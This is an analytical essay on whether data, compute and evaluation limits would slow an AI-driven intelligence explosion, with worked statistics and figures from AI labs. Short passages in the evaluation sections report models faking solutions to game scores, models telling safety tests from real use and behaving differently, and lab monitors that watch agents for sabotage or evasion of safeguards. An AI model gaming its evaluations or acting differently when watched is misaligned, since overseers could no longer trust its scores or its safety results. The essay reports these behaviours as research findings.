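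Scale-dependent methods also make small experiments less reliable. A new method might be 20% less efficient than the current one in a small test, but have a relative efficiency that grows with compute^0.1. It would match the current method in a run about nine times larger, and be 1.6 times as efficient in a run a thousand times larger. A laboratory that tested it at only one small size would reject it. Testing it at two sizes, one ten times the other, would reveal the trend unless random variation between runs hid it.

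Good researchers can therefore recover some of what small experiments miss, by choosing the sizes well and extrapolating carefully. Whitfill and Wu's second version represents this skill as x, and they note that a constant x does not affect whether an intelligence explosion occurs. If AI researchers became steadily better than people at predicting large runs from small ones, x would rise, and the same chips would provide more useful experiments each year.

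They would still need a large training run to benefit from a method that works best at scale. A company like OpenAI in 2024, which spent about a tenth of its R&D compute on final runs, could make its next run up to ten times larger without buying more chips. If the benefit of a similar method grew with the transformer's exponent, a tenfold larger run would increase it about 2.6-fold. But the company could make this increase only once, and it would have no chips left for experiments during the run.

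## Data: what successive models can learn from

Retraining with the same method, data and compute produces roughly the same model, however quickly it is done, so it helps only if at least one of these has changed. More compute can't make up for unchanged data indefinitely. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens of web text. With a standard method, too many passes made the models worse at predicting new text, because they had begun to fit the quirks of the old text. Making the models bigger didn't solve the problem, as one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

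### Three kinds of shortage

Tom Davidson's essay *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) distinguishes three ways a lab can run short of data.

| Shortage | What the company lacks | Example from AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More of what it already has | More bug-fixing tasks of the usual difficulty |
| Quality | Better examples of skills the data already covers | An expert's step-by-step design of an experiment, when the company has only a student's |
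| Coverage | Examples of skills the data leaves out | Records of how researchers choose which idea to test, when the company has only their finished papers |

Copying a model helps most with the quantity of training data. Ten thousand instances can write many bug-fixing tasks, but if the model hasn't learned how good researchers choose ideas, running more copies won't supply examples of how they do it. Davidson notes that code is abundant, but there is much less data showing good judgement about what to investigate.

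### How much human-written text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of text good enough for training, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Frontier models now train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, so the largest training sets may already be near the low end of the 90% interval.

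Web text grows by only 3% a year, by Kim and colleagues' estimate, while the compute spent on pretraining quadruples. Developers who want the best model for their compute usually increase the model's size, N, and its data, D, by the same factor, so by the 6ND rule they need twice the text for four times the compute. A company that used 50 trillion tokens this year would want 400 trillion three years from now, which is more than the central estimate of all the text available.

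Developers can train a model on the same text several times. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites an earlier finding that repeating text for up to four passes is nearly as good as using fresh text, but that the benefit falls quickly after that. The 300 trillion figure already allows for such repetition.

Kim and colleagues got more out of repeated text by penalising large weights up to 30 times as strongly as usual, which discourages memorising, and by averaging the predictions of several separately trained models (an ensemble). They estimate that, with unlimited compute, the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to do as well. In a test closer to commercial practice, they gave existing models further training on maths text. An ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens beat a model given ordinary training on all 73 billion.

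Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that an ensemble with 18 billion weights in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. That is a tenfold reduction in data, but the training sets were tiny. Even 10 trillion tokens is 100,000 times as much text as Q Labs used, and only extrapolation suggests that the reduction would hold at that size.

Making the most of limited data can also slow retraining. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that getting the best possible model from a fixed set of text can take an impractical number of training steps. Extra chips can speed up a long sequence of steps only so far, so a company short of text may have to choose between training a better model and finishing sooner.

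### Buying expert work and practice tasks

Companies increasingly pay people to make data that the web doesn't contain. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, which recruits such experts, said in July that its annual recurring revenue had reached $2 billion, as Lazarus (2026) reported in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*.

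In China, suppliers quote 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for a single record of a user's actions, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of work. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) adds that AI developers there now test whether purchased data improves a model, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was a mess.

Reinforcement learning requires environments, which are tasks with automatic scoring. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at AI laboratories and environment start-ups. Several put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task. A copy of a simple website for a model to practise on costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling environments and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of website copies.

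Anthropic was considering spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, according to a September 2025 article in The Information that Barber and Denain cite. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. The people Barber and Denain interviewed were less worried about finding experts than about managing them and checking their work. A bad task can reward a model for cheating, and a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. Each model generation therefore uses up some of the tasks and needs harder ones than the last.

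Bad tasks also waste compute. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts at each task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens. Using a task once then costs $480, and using it five times costs $2,400. Mechanize sells such tasks, and a laboratory that runs its own model may pay less for tokens, but the compute wasted on a bad task can cost more than the laboratory saved by buying a cheap one.

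AI systems can help build environments, but the supply is still limited by the availability of human experts. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs makes environments for several leading developers, says the work depends heavily on human expertise. His company needs specialists who can trick AI agents into following hidden malicious instructions, and the supply of good ones is limited.

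Some work is hard to turn into practice tasks. In an interview with the maths educator Grant Sanderson on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that a model needs both a checkable result and the ability to repeat the task many times from the same starting point. A company can copy a software project and start hundreds of attempts from the same state, but it can't do that with a day of trading, because the market has changed. In AI research, a model can practise small experiments this way, but nobody can afford to repeat a frontier training run hundreds of times.

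### When a model can learn from model output

A company might avoid all this expense by training new models on text that older ones wrote. If this is done carelessly, each generation gets worse. Suppose a fact appears in one of every thousand passages of human text, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand passages. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If none does, a successor trained only on those passages can't learn the fact. Over many generations, more and more rare material disappears, and mistakes can build up in what remains.

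Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this decline in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a series of small language models, each on the output of the one before, and the models got worse at predicting real text. When they kept a tenth of the original human text in each round, the models got only slightly worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that models don't collapse if developers keep the human text and add generated text to it.

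A model's output can also improve its successor. Kim and colleagues trained one model on the output of an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage at an eighth of the size. A new model that learned from a single model of the same design also predicted text better than that model did.

A model's output is most useful for AI research when a program can check it. Suppose a model solves 300 of 1,000 maths problems, and a checker discards the 700 wrong answers. The remaining 300 are better than the model's usual work, so training on them can improve the model. Transformer reports that this works fairly well for maths and code. It works less well for judging whether a research programme is promising, since finding out may take months of experiments.

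The checking and rewriting also use chips. Transformer mentions guesses that generating data takes around 20% of AI companies' compute. A company can replace some human data with AI labour, but that leaves fewer chips for its experiments.

### Davidson's case for a slowdown without a stop

Davidson thinks data could significantly delay the point at which AI systems match human AI researchers. He defines this as the point when a company would make about as much progress using only its AI systems as using only its people. If reinforcement learning continues to teach narrow skills, developers may have to create data for most parts of the research process before AI systems reach that point.

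Once AI systems have reached that point, Davidson expects a shortage in the quantity of data to matter little, because researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment and software progress doesn't depend on having more and more of it. But he identifies two other factors that would slow a software intelligence explosion.

Data becomes harder to improve once it is better than the best human work. Until then, a company can filter out bad text, pay experts for demonstrations, or have a model rebuild software that people have already written. Beyond that level, there are no human examples to collect, so AI systems have to produce better examples than any they have seen, for instance by thinking about each one for much longer. Davidson points out that reinforcement learning can already do this in some areas, because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve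 it.

The other brake, which he calls the paradigm tax, is the lack of writing about new inventions. Today's models work well with the transformer because their training data includes millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. If AI systems invent a replacement, the next model will have only a few papers about it to learn from. A person might learn the new design from those papers, but a model that needs far more examples might not. AI systems could therefore match human researchers on old methods but fall behind them on methods that AI systems invented. They could write a large and varied literature about each new method, but that takes time and compute.

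Davidson argues that both brakes make each step harder by about the same amount. Progress still accelerates if every step takes 50% longer, as long as each step would otherwise have been shorter than the last. He would be surprised if the two brakes together made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

### Whether every step has the same handicap

Suppose that without data problems, three successive improvements in AI researchers would take 12, 9 and 6.75 months. The effect of data problems on these times depends on whether the problems grow.

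| | Step 1, months | Step 2, months | Step 3, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handicap | 12 | 9 | 6.75 |
| Each step takes 1.5 times as long | 18 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| The handicap is 1.5, then 2.25, then 3.4 | 18 | 20.3 | 22.8 |

In this example, progress accelerates as long as the handicap grows by less than a third at each step. Nobody has measured how fast the handicap would grow, so Davidson's conclusion rests on an argument about what each step would be like.

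The handicap might grow if checking the work gets harder faster than AI systems get better at checking. A program can time a piece of code no matter how capable the AI that wrote it. There is no similar automatic test for a new theory of how models learn, and the checker may have to be nearly as good as the author. The handicap might also shrink, because better AI researchers should be better at making data. Davidson argues that the paradigm tax disappears entirely once models can learn a new method without a large human literature.

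He also notes that data in many areas has already come close to the best human level. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the ceiling may matter little. That is a fair point, but it is more relevant to approaching the ceiling than to going far above it. The Navier–Stokes run is better evidence that models can go beyond existing human work, though it comes from mathematics, where results are unusually easy to check.

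### Whether models have become better at learning

Both of Davidson's brakes would weaken if models were more sample-efficient, meaning they needed less data to learn a skill. People are far more sample-efficient than models. Patel estimates in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has seen 100,000 times as many.

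Larger models learn more from the same text, but not enough to close that gap. A standard formula for a model's prediction error is

error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β,

where E is the error that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The second term falls as the model grows, and the third falls as its data grows. In a model that makes the best use of its training compute, the two terms are about equal. An infinitely large model would remove the second term, so the third could double without making the model worse. With a published β of about 0.28, the model could then manage with 2^(1 ÷ 0.28), or 12, times less data. Patel gives a similar factor of about 10.

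It isn't clear that sample efficiency has improved much in recent years. Patel thinks most progress has come from more and better data. His evidence is indirect. Openly released models lag the leaders by only about four months, and rivals can copy data more easily than secret training methods, because they can collect a model's answers. But methods also spread when researchers publish or change jobs. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* also calls data research the foundation of algorithmic progress.

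If they are right, forecasts based on past software progress are too optimistic about progress above the human level. When a company reaches the same score with half the compute because it bought better examples, that counts as a software improvement, but above the human level there are no experts to buy examples from. Davidson accepts that much of the measured progress may have come from better examples. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes experiments to isolate the contribution of data, which would help more than further argument about the historical trend.

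Davidson is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human sample efficiency, but he expects AI researchers to succeed through some combination of better training methods, learning from material in a model's context, synthetic data and entirely new designs. Human learning shows that this efficiency is possible, but not that a laboratory can quickly work out how to achieve it. The ensembles show that developers can already use more compute to make up for limited data, but compute hardly grows during a software intelligence explosion.

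Poor sample efficiency may also matter less for a model than for a person because, as Patel points out, a company can spread the cost of teaching a model over billions of sessions. Having a thousand experts teach a model a common research task could be worthwhile if every instance can do the task afterwards. Doing the same for a method that researchers will replace next month is much less attractive.

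### The case for a longer delay

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that better sample efficiency would not solve the main problem, which is that the relevant data doesn't exist for most tasks. For example, the web contains plenty of advice about raising money for a company, but hardly any step-by-step records of people doing it. Reed doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because some of the missing information, such as what customers will buy, doesn't exist until someone tries to sell them something.

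Davidson replies that AI systems don't need to know every job in advance if they have a good method for learning them. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, used the same method to master chess and Go, even though a model trained on chess can't play Go. The transformer, which researchers developed for text, also works for images and sound. AI researchers could develop a learning method on some digital tasks, then test it on very different digital tasks and a few real-world ones.

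The examples show that learning methods can transfer, but not that little data is enough. AlphaZero could play each game as many times as needed under fixed rules, and image transformers learned from large collections of images. Reed also asks how researchers in a data centre could tell which learning method is best without varied real problems to test them on. Davidson's plan includes some real tasks, so the disagreement is largely about how many are needed and how long they would take.

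If everyone cooperated, collecting data could be quick. Davidson calculates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would provide about 300 years of experience in a job. He acknowledges that companies may refuse to share such records, but guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. Reed told Transformer that even filming and interviewing every employee of the chipmaker TSMC would take months, that the first attempt wouldn't work, and that such delays could add several years to the process.

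Most of these obstacles concern work outside AI laboratories. An AI company already has the code, experiment records and researchers, and it can test a new model on real research the same day. Davidson's case is therefore much stronger for AI research than for the whole economy.

Reed's objection still applies to the parts of research that people rarely write down or repeat, such as coordinating dozens of projects or running a huge cluster. A laboratory that completes four frontier training runs a year gets only four new examples of the problems that appear at that scale. More copies of its AI researchers could study those runs more closely, but they would have to wait about three months for the next one.

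## Evaluation: finding out whether a new version is better

Pretraining produces one new base model every few months, but fine-tuning can turn that model into hundreds of candidates within days. The company then has to find out which, if any, improve on the current version. The easier candidates are to produce, the more the pace of development depends on how quickly and accurately the company can judge them.

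### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose the current version of a model answers 50% of a certain kind of question correctly and a new version answers 51%. On a small test, luck can easily hide that gain or reverse it. If each version answers its own random sample of questions, the number each one needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms, so that two equally good versions appear to differ in only 5% of comparisons. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. With success rates of 0.50 and 0.51, n is 7.84 × 0.4999 ÷ 0.0001, or about 39,000.

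An agent that uses 500,000 tokens per task, at $15 per million, costs $7.50 per attempt, so testing one version on 39,000 tasks would cost about $294,000. Few benchmarks have that many tasks, and METR's January suite had 228. A test with 228 separate tasks for each version would reliably detect only gains of about 13 percentage points or more.

Giving both versions the same questions makes it much easier to tell which is better. Only questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong help distinguish them, so the share of these questions roughly replaces the bracket with p₁ and p₂ in the formula.

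| Share of questions on which the versions disagree | Questions needed to detect a one-point gain |
|---|---|
| 50% (as if their answers were unrelated) | 39,000 |
| 20% | 15,700 |
| 10% | 7,800 |
| 4% | 3,100 |

A fine-tuned model usually gets the same result as its parent on most questions, so this method helps most with small changes. But small changes bring small gains. If a change alters the result on 1% of questions and raises the score by 0.1 percentage points, detecting the gain takes about 78,000 questions. A laboratory that improves its models through many such steps can't confirm each one separately at a reasonable cost.

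### Why the best of many candidates disappoints

Another problem is that the top scorer in a large group is usually lucky as well as good. For example, a company might have 100 candidates whose true success rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Testing each on a separate set of 1,000 questions adds random error with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. On average, the top score is then 4.7 points above the mean, but the true success rate of the candidate that earned it is only 1.3 points above the mean.

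| Candidates | Questions for each | Apparent gain, points | Real gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Asking each candidate ten times as many questions helps slightly more than testing a hundred times as many candidates, and it requires a tenth as many answers in total. A company that can make candidates almost for free should therefore spend much of its compute on testing them.

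Testing the winner again on fresh questions gives an unbiased score, but only the first time. If researchers keep choosing versions by their scores on those questions, the scores become inflated too.

### Where a score arrives in minutes

Research on small language models avoids most of these difficulties. A score for how well a model predicts text is precise because it averages over many tokens, and a small model can be scored after a few minutes of training. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used this kind of score to automate a series of experiments. According to VentureBeat, an AI agent edits a training program, trains a small model for about five minutes on one chip, and keeps the change if the model predicts new text better. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries another.

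In two days the agent ran about 700 experiments and kept about 20 changes. Applied together to a larger model, these changes cut the time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

Some of the 20 improvements may have been luck. If none of the 700 changes had any effect, random variation between training runs would still have produced about six new best scores, and the agent would have kept all six. The result on the larger model is better evidence, because the agent had not used that model to choose the changes. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent worked on a model with a depth of 12, and the improvements carried over to one with a depth of 24. Fortune (2026) points out that even the larger model was still fairly small.

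The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, has a much longer record. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of text prediction as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. When METR (2026) analysed its history in April, 36 contributors had set 77 records since May 2024 and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR classified the ideas by depth and found that shallow and moderate ones, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting a setting, accounted for a speed-up of about 21-fold, and deeper ideas for the remaining factor of 1.5.

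Four of the records credited an AI agent, each alongside a person. All four ideas were shallow or moderate, but so were most recent human ideas, and METR says it can't tell from four cases whether agents' ideas are shallower than people's. The list of records also leaves out failed attempts, the compute the agents used and how much help they had. In July, METR (2026) cautioned that reports of AI contributions to such problems favour successes, which makes the results hard to generalise.

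The time lost to failed ideas is clearer for people. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also asked an AI model to estimate the work behind each record. The Decoder reports that both methods gave roughly 16 hours for each 1% speed-up, and that the contributors said most of the time went into ideas that didn't work. By then the total speed-up had reached 33-fold, equivalent to about 350 successive 1% speed-ups. At 16 hours each, these took about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person.

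Agents have since done this kind of work on a larger scale. For Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Codex and Claude Code spent two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. They ran about 10,000 experiments and reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. In a later comparison by Prime Intellect, Claude Fable 5 started from 3,290 steps and got down to 2,726 in 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record, which by then was 2,600. Agents can do useful research when a program scores every attempt, although the best human entry was still ahead in the later comparison.

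### Whether small-model gains carry over

At least one speedrun idea has helped far larger models. Muon, a method for adjusting the weights during training, first appeared in the third record, and the developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 later used it in models thousands of times the size. But Muon is famous because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence that ideas from the other 76 records would also help large models. Some methods work only at small scale or only at large scale.

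A developer can test promising changes on progressively larger models, but confirming an idea soon takes more computing than finding it. Karpathy's 700 experiments would take about 58 chip-hours at five minutes each. A single test of the combined changes on a model 100 times as large, trained on 100 times as much text, would take about 830 chip-hours. If AI agents find ideas faster, a company therefore has more large experiments to run, unless the agents also get better at predicting which ideas will work on larger models.

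### Benchmarks that no longer separate models

As models improve, researchers also run out of tests that are hard enough. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that a benchmark can't distinguish a good model from an extremely good one if both score 100%, or two bad models if both score zero. It is informative only while models score in between, and they now pass through that range quickly.

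METR's time horizon estimates become less precise as models near the top of its task suite's range. By METR's count, only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January suite took people eight hours or more. Soon afterwards, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. With so few long tasks, METR couldn't tell whether the model could handle most of a day's work or more than a week's.

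Harder tests are available. Kan, Megalaa and Patel introduced GDPx in November (*GDPx*, 2026). Its tasks cover 11 fields, including AI research, and the best model scores just 12%. The same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

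Keeping up with that trend takes a lot of skilled work, because somebody has to measure how long the tasks take people. Wijk, Lin and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts from human experts for *RE-Bench*, an older set of seven AI research tasks, for a total of 568 hours. The same number of attempts at 40-hour tasks would take 2,840 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the human time needed for each attempt at a frontier task will grow about tenfold a year.

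Evaluators often estimate how long people take on long tasks instead of measuring it, which makes the time horizon less certain but affects its trend less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's figures under different assumptions about these human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

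Multiplying a model's time horizon by the same factor may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. A tenfold increase in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Long tasks also delay the result. If an agent needs three days for a task, extra chips let it attempt many such tasks at once, but the first scores still take three days. But shorter trials can give the wrong answer. When Wijk and colleagues allowed two hours per task, the best agents of the time scored four times as high as the human experts. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

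### Judging research

A program can't easily tell whether a proposed research project is worth doing. METR's new suite includes two tasks of this kind: designing new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers score, and rating philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at rating arguments. Models are getting better at designing evaluations, though. METR rates recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas the best models a year ago were clearly below it.

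Even in programming, code that passes automatic tests may not be good enough to use. In a study included in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of several software projects reviewed code that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests and would have rejected about half of it. A new version that passes more tests therefore doesn't necessarily produce more usable code.

The difference is larger in ordinary research work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. The lengths calculated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google found. The benchmark figures were converted from one index to another, which may explain part of the gap. OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite. A company choosing between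 two versions for research needs to know which is better at its employees' tasks, and benchmarks may rank the versions differently.

### Models that game their scores

Adding questions to a test reduces random error but doesn't correct for cheating. Suppose two versions of a model can each solve half of a set of tasks, but the new one also passes 4% of the remaining tasks by faking a solution. The new version scores 52% and the old one 50%, and a larger test would make the evaluator more confident that the model had improved when it hadn't.

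Selecting the best of many candidates makes this worse. If 100 equally good candidates take one of the 1,000-question tests, and 5 of them have learned a trick that adds 5 points to their scores, one of those 5 will almost always come first. If the company then trains its next model on the winner's output, that model may learn the trick too.

NIST, the US standards agency, warns that cheating by models already causes problems for evaluators and may get worse if more capable models find new ways to cheat. Blocking known methods helps, but somebody usually has to read what the agent did to discover unknown ones. In *PostTrainBench*, for example, anyone who looked only at the scores would have mistaken the runs that used forbidden data for progress.

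Safety tests have a related weakness. Another METR study, covering 19 alignment tests and 36 ability tests, found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the simulated setting looks fake. If a model behaves better when it recognises a safety test, a good result may not predict how it will behave in real use.

### Reviews and pauses

Developers also deliberately slow themselves down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides safeguards into three stages: research, internal use and external release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. Staff can also order a research job to stop, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds.

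These checks take little time unless they find something. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks, and that its teams must now pause a run if they can't dismiss an alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. Even after the two-week pause, a significant number of jobs remained on hold until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

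Two weeks is about a tenth of the 133 days between the releases of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the slowdown on 7 August. OpenAI then ran more tests, and its *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that the model had reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI released it to customers two days later, with stronger safeguards.

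Monitoring also uses compute continuously. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra compute during development at 20%. If that applied to all research, the same chips would do 83% as much work. Greenblatt's formula gives compute an exponent of 0.45, so progress would be about 8% slower. That is small compared with the gains companies hope to get from AI researchers, but over 133 days it would delay progress about as much as a pause of ten or eleven days.

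Safety reviews take longer than other tests partly because they look for rare events. To be 95% confident that a fault occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 sessions, an evaluator needs to run about 30,000 test sessions without seeing it. Even then, the fault could occur up to 100,000 times in a billion sessions.

Independent reviewers also need time with the model. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days to test it and used five tasks. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this conclusion mainly on the model's results on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun and on information from Anthropic. Even a specialist group's verdict may therefore depend heavily on a single task and on what the developer chooses to tell it.

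A two-week review is manageable for a model that took months to build. But Cursor can update its coding model every five hours, so about 67 versions could appear in that time. Companies can run quick automatic checks on each small update and save the thorough review for larger ones. A quick check may miss a loss of a tenth of a point, but 67 such losses add up to almost 7 points. To catch this gradual decline, the company has to compare the newest version with both the previous one and one from weeks earlier.

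### How far AI reviewers can help

AI systems can take over much of this work. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI already uses automated investigators to check its agents' actions and reasoning for signs of theft, sabotage or attempts to evade safeguards. AI systems can also find faults in experiments. One of the agents credited in the NanoGPT speedrun discovered that the training program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

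Cheap copies of an AI reviewer can compensate for its random errors by judging more cases. Suppose the reviewer agrees with human experts on 80% of cases and errs equally often in both directions. A one-point improvement then appears as 0.6 points in its verdicts, so detecting it takes about 109,000 cases instead of 39,000. A company can afford that if each verdict costs a few cents.

Collecting more verdicts from an AI reviewer doesn't correct a consistent bias. If the reviewer prefers long answers and the new version writes longer ones, a million verdicts will still favour the new version. People have to check a random sample of the cases to measure the bias. If the reviewer agrees with people on 80% of cases, they still need to judge 64% as many cases as they would without it, even if it judges an unlimited number. With 95% agreement, they need to judge only 19% as many, or about 7,400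 instead of 39,000.

AI reviewers therefore save little human work until they are very accurate. They can reach that level most easily in code and mathematics, where tests and proofs reveal their mistakes. Epoch AI found the clearest acceleration in AI progress in these two fields. METR's tests suggest that models are not yet as good at choosing research directions as the people they would have to replace.

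Some results take a long time to appear, whether a human or an AI judges them. If a new training method shows its value only in a three-month run, an AI reviewer can stop the run early when the method is clearly failing, but comparing two methods that perform similarly still takes three months.

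## How much AI has sped up AI development so far

AI can help researchers write code many times faster while their company's models improve only a little faster. Figures for the speedup at Anthropic alone range from just under 2 times to 12 times, largely because they measure different things. Code output is how much code the staff produce. Individual productivity covers everything a researcher does, including reading, planning and interpreting results. The pace of research is how quickly the company finds software improvements, and the pace of capability is how quickly its models get better.

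### Why each gain is smaller than the last

Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much finished code into the company's codebase per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The table shows what effect that gain had on the models.

| Measure | Gain | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Code output | 8 | Anthropic's own count |
| Individual productivity | 2.8 | Coding was half of a researcher's work, and AI helps with nothing else |
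| Pace of research | 1.8 | Experiment compute stays the same |
| Pace of capability | 1.4 | Software supplied half of earlier progress, and training compute grows as before |

In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa calculated how much research speeds up when researchers produce eight times as much code, though some of his colleagues disagree with the modelling. If coding and other work each account for half of research output, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, eight times the code multiplies a researcher's output by 2.8 (8^0.5). With experiment compute unchanged, Greenblatt's formula raises labour to the power 0.55, so research becomes 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55).

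Models also improve because companies train them with more compute, which faster coding doesn't directly affect. Suppose software and training compute each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. If software now contributes 1.8 units and training compute still contributes one, the total is 2.8 instead of 2, so an eightfold increase in code would have led to a 1.4-fold increase in the pace of capability progress.

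### What Anthropic reports about its own work

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June. The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code, the company's coding agent, launched in February 2025. Lines of code rose eightfold, but Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

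The quality of the code doesn't seem to have fallen. Many employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about as good by the following spring. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. But a Claude model graded whether each session had succeeded, and the mix of tasks may have changed.

Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic had not considered the fixes worth four years of anyone's time, so it did not necessarily gain four years of valuable labour.

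Anthropic also tested whether Claude could carry out research. In one project, a team of Claude agents had to find a way for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

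Claude improved even more at a narrower task, making the code that trains a small model run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the 52-fold result is weak evidence of how much faster Claude could make real training.

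Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic searched its records for moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the researcher or the AI had chosen the better next step. Opus 4.5 won 51% of 129 comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

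But these were moments when the person had chosen badly. In 127 cases where the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Even if every research decision were like the cases in one of these two sets, Mythos Preview would beat people overall only if people chose badly more than two-thirds of the time. The test shows that models' research judgement is improving, but not that it is better than a researcher's.

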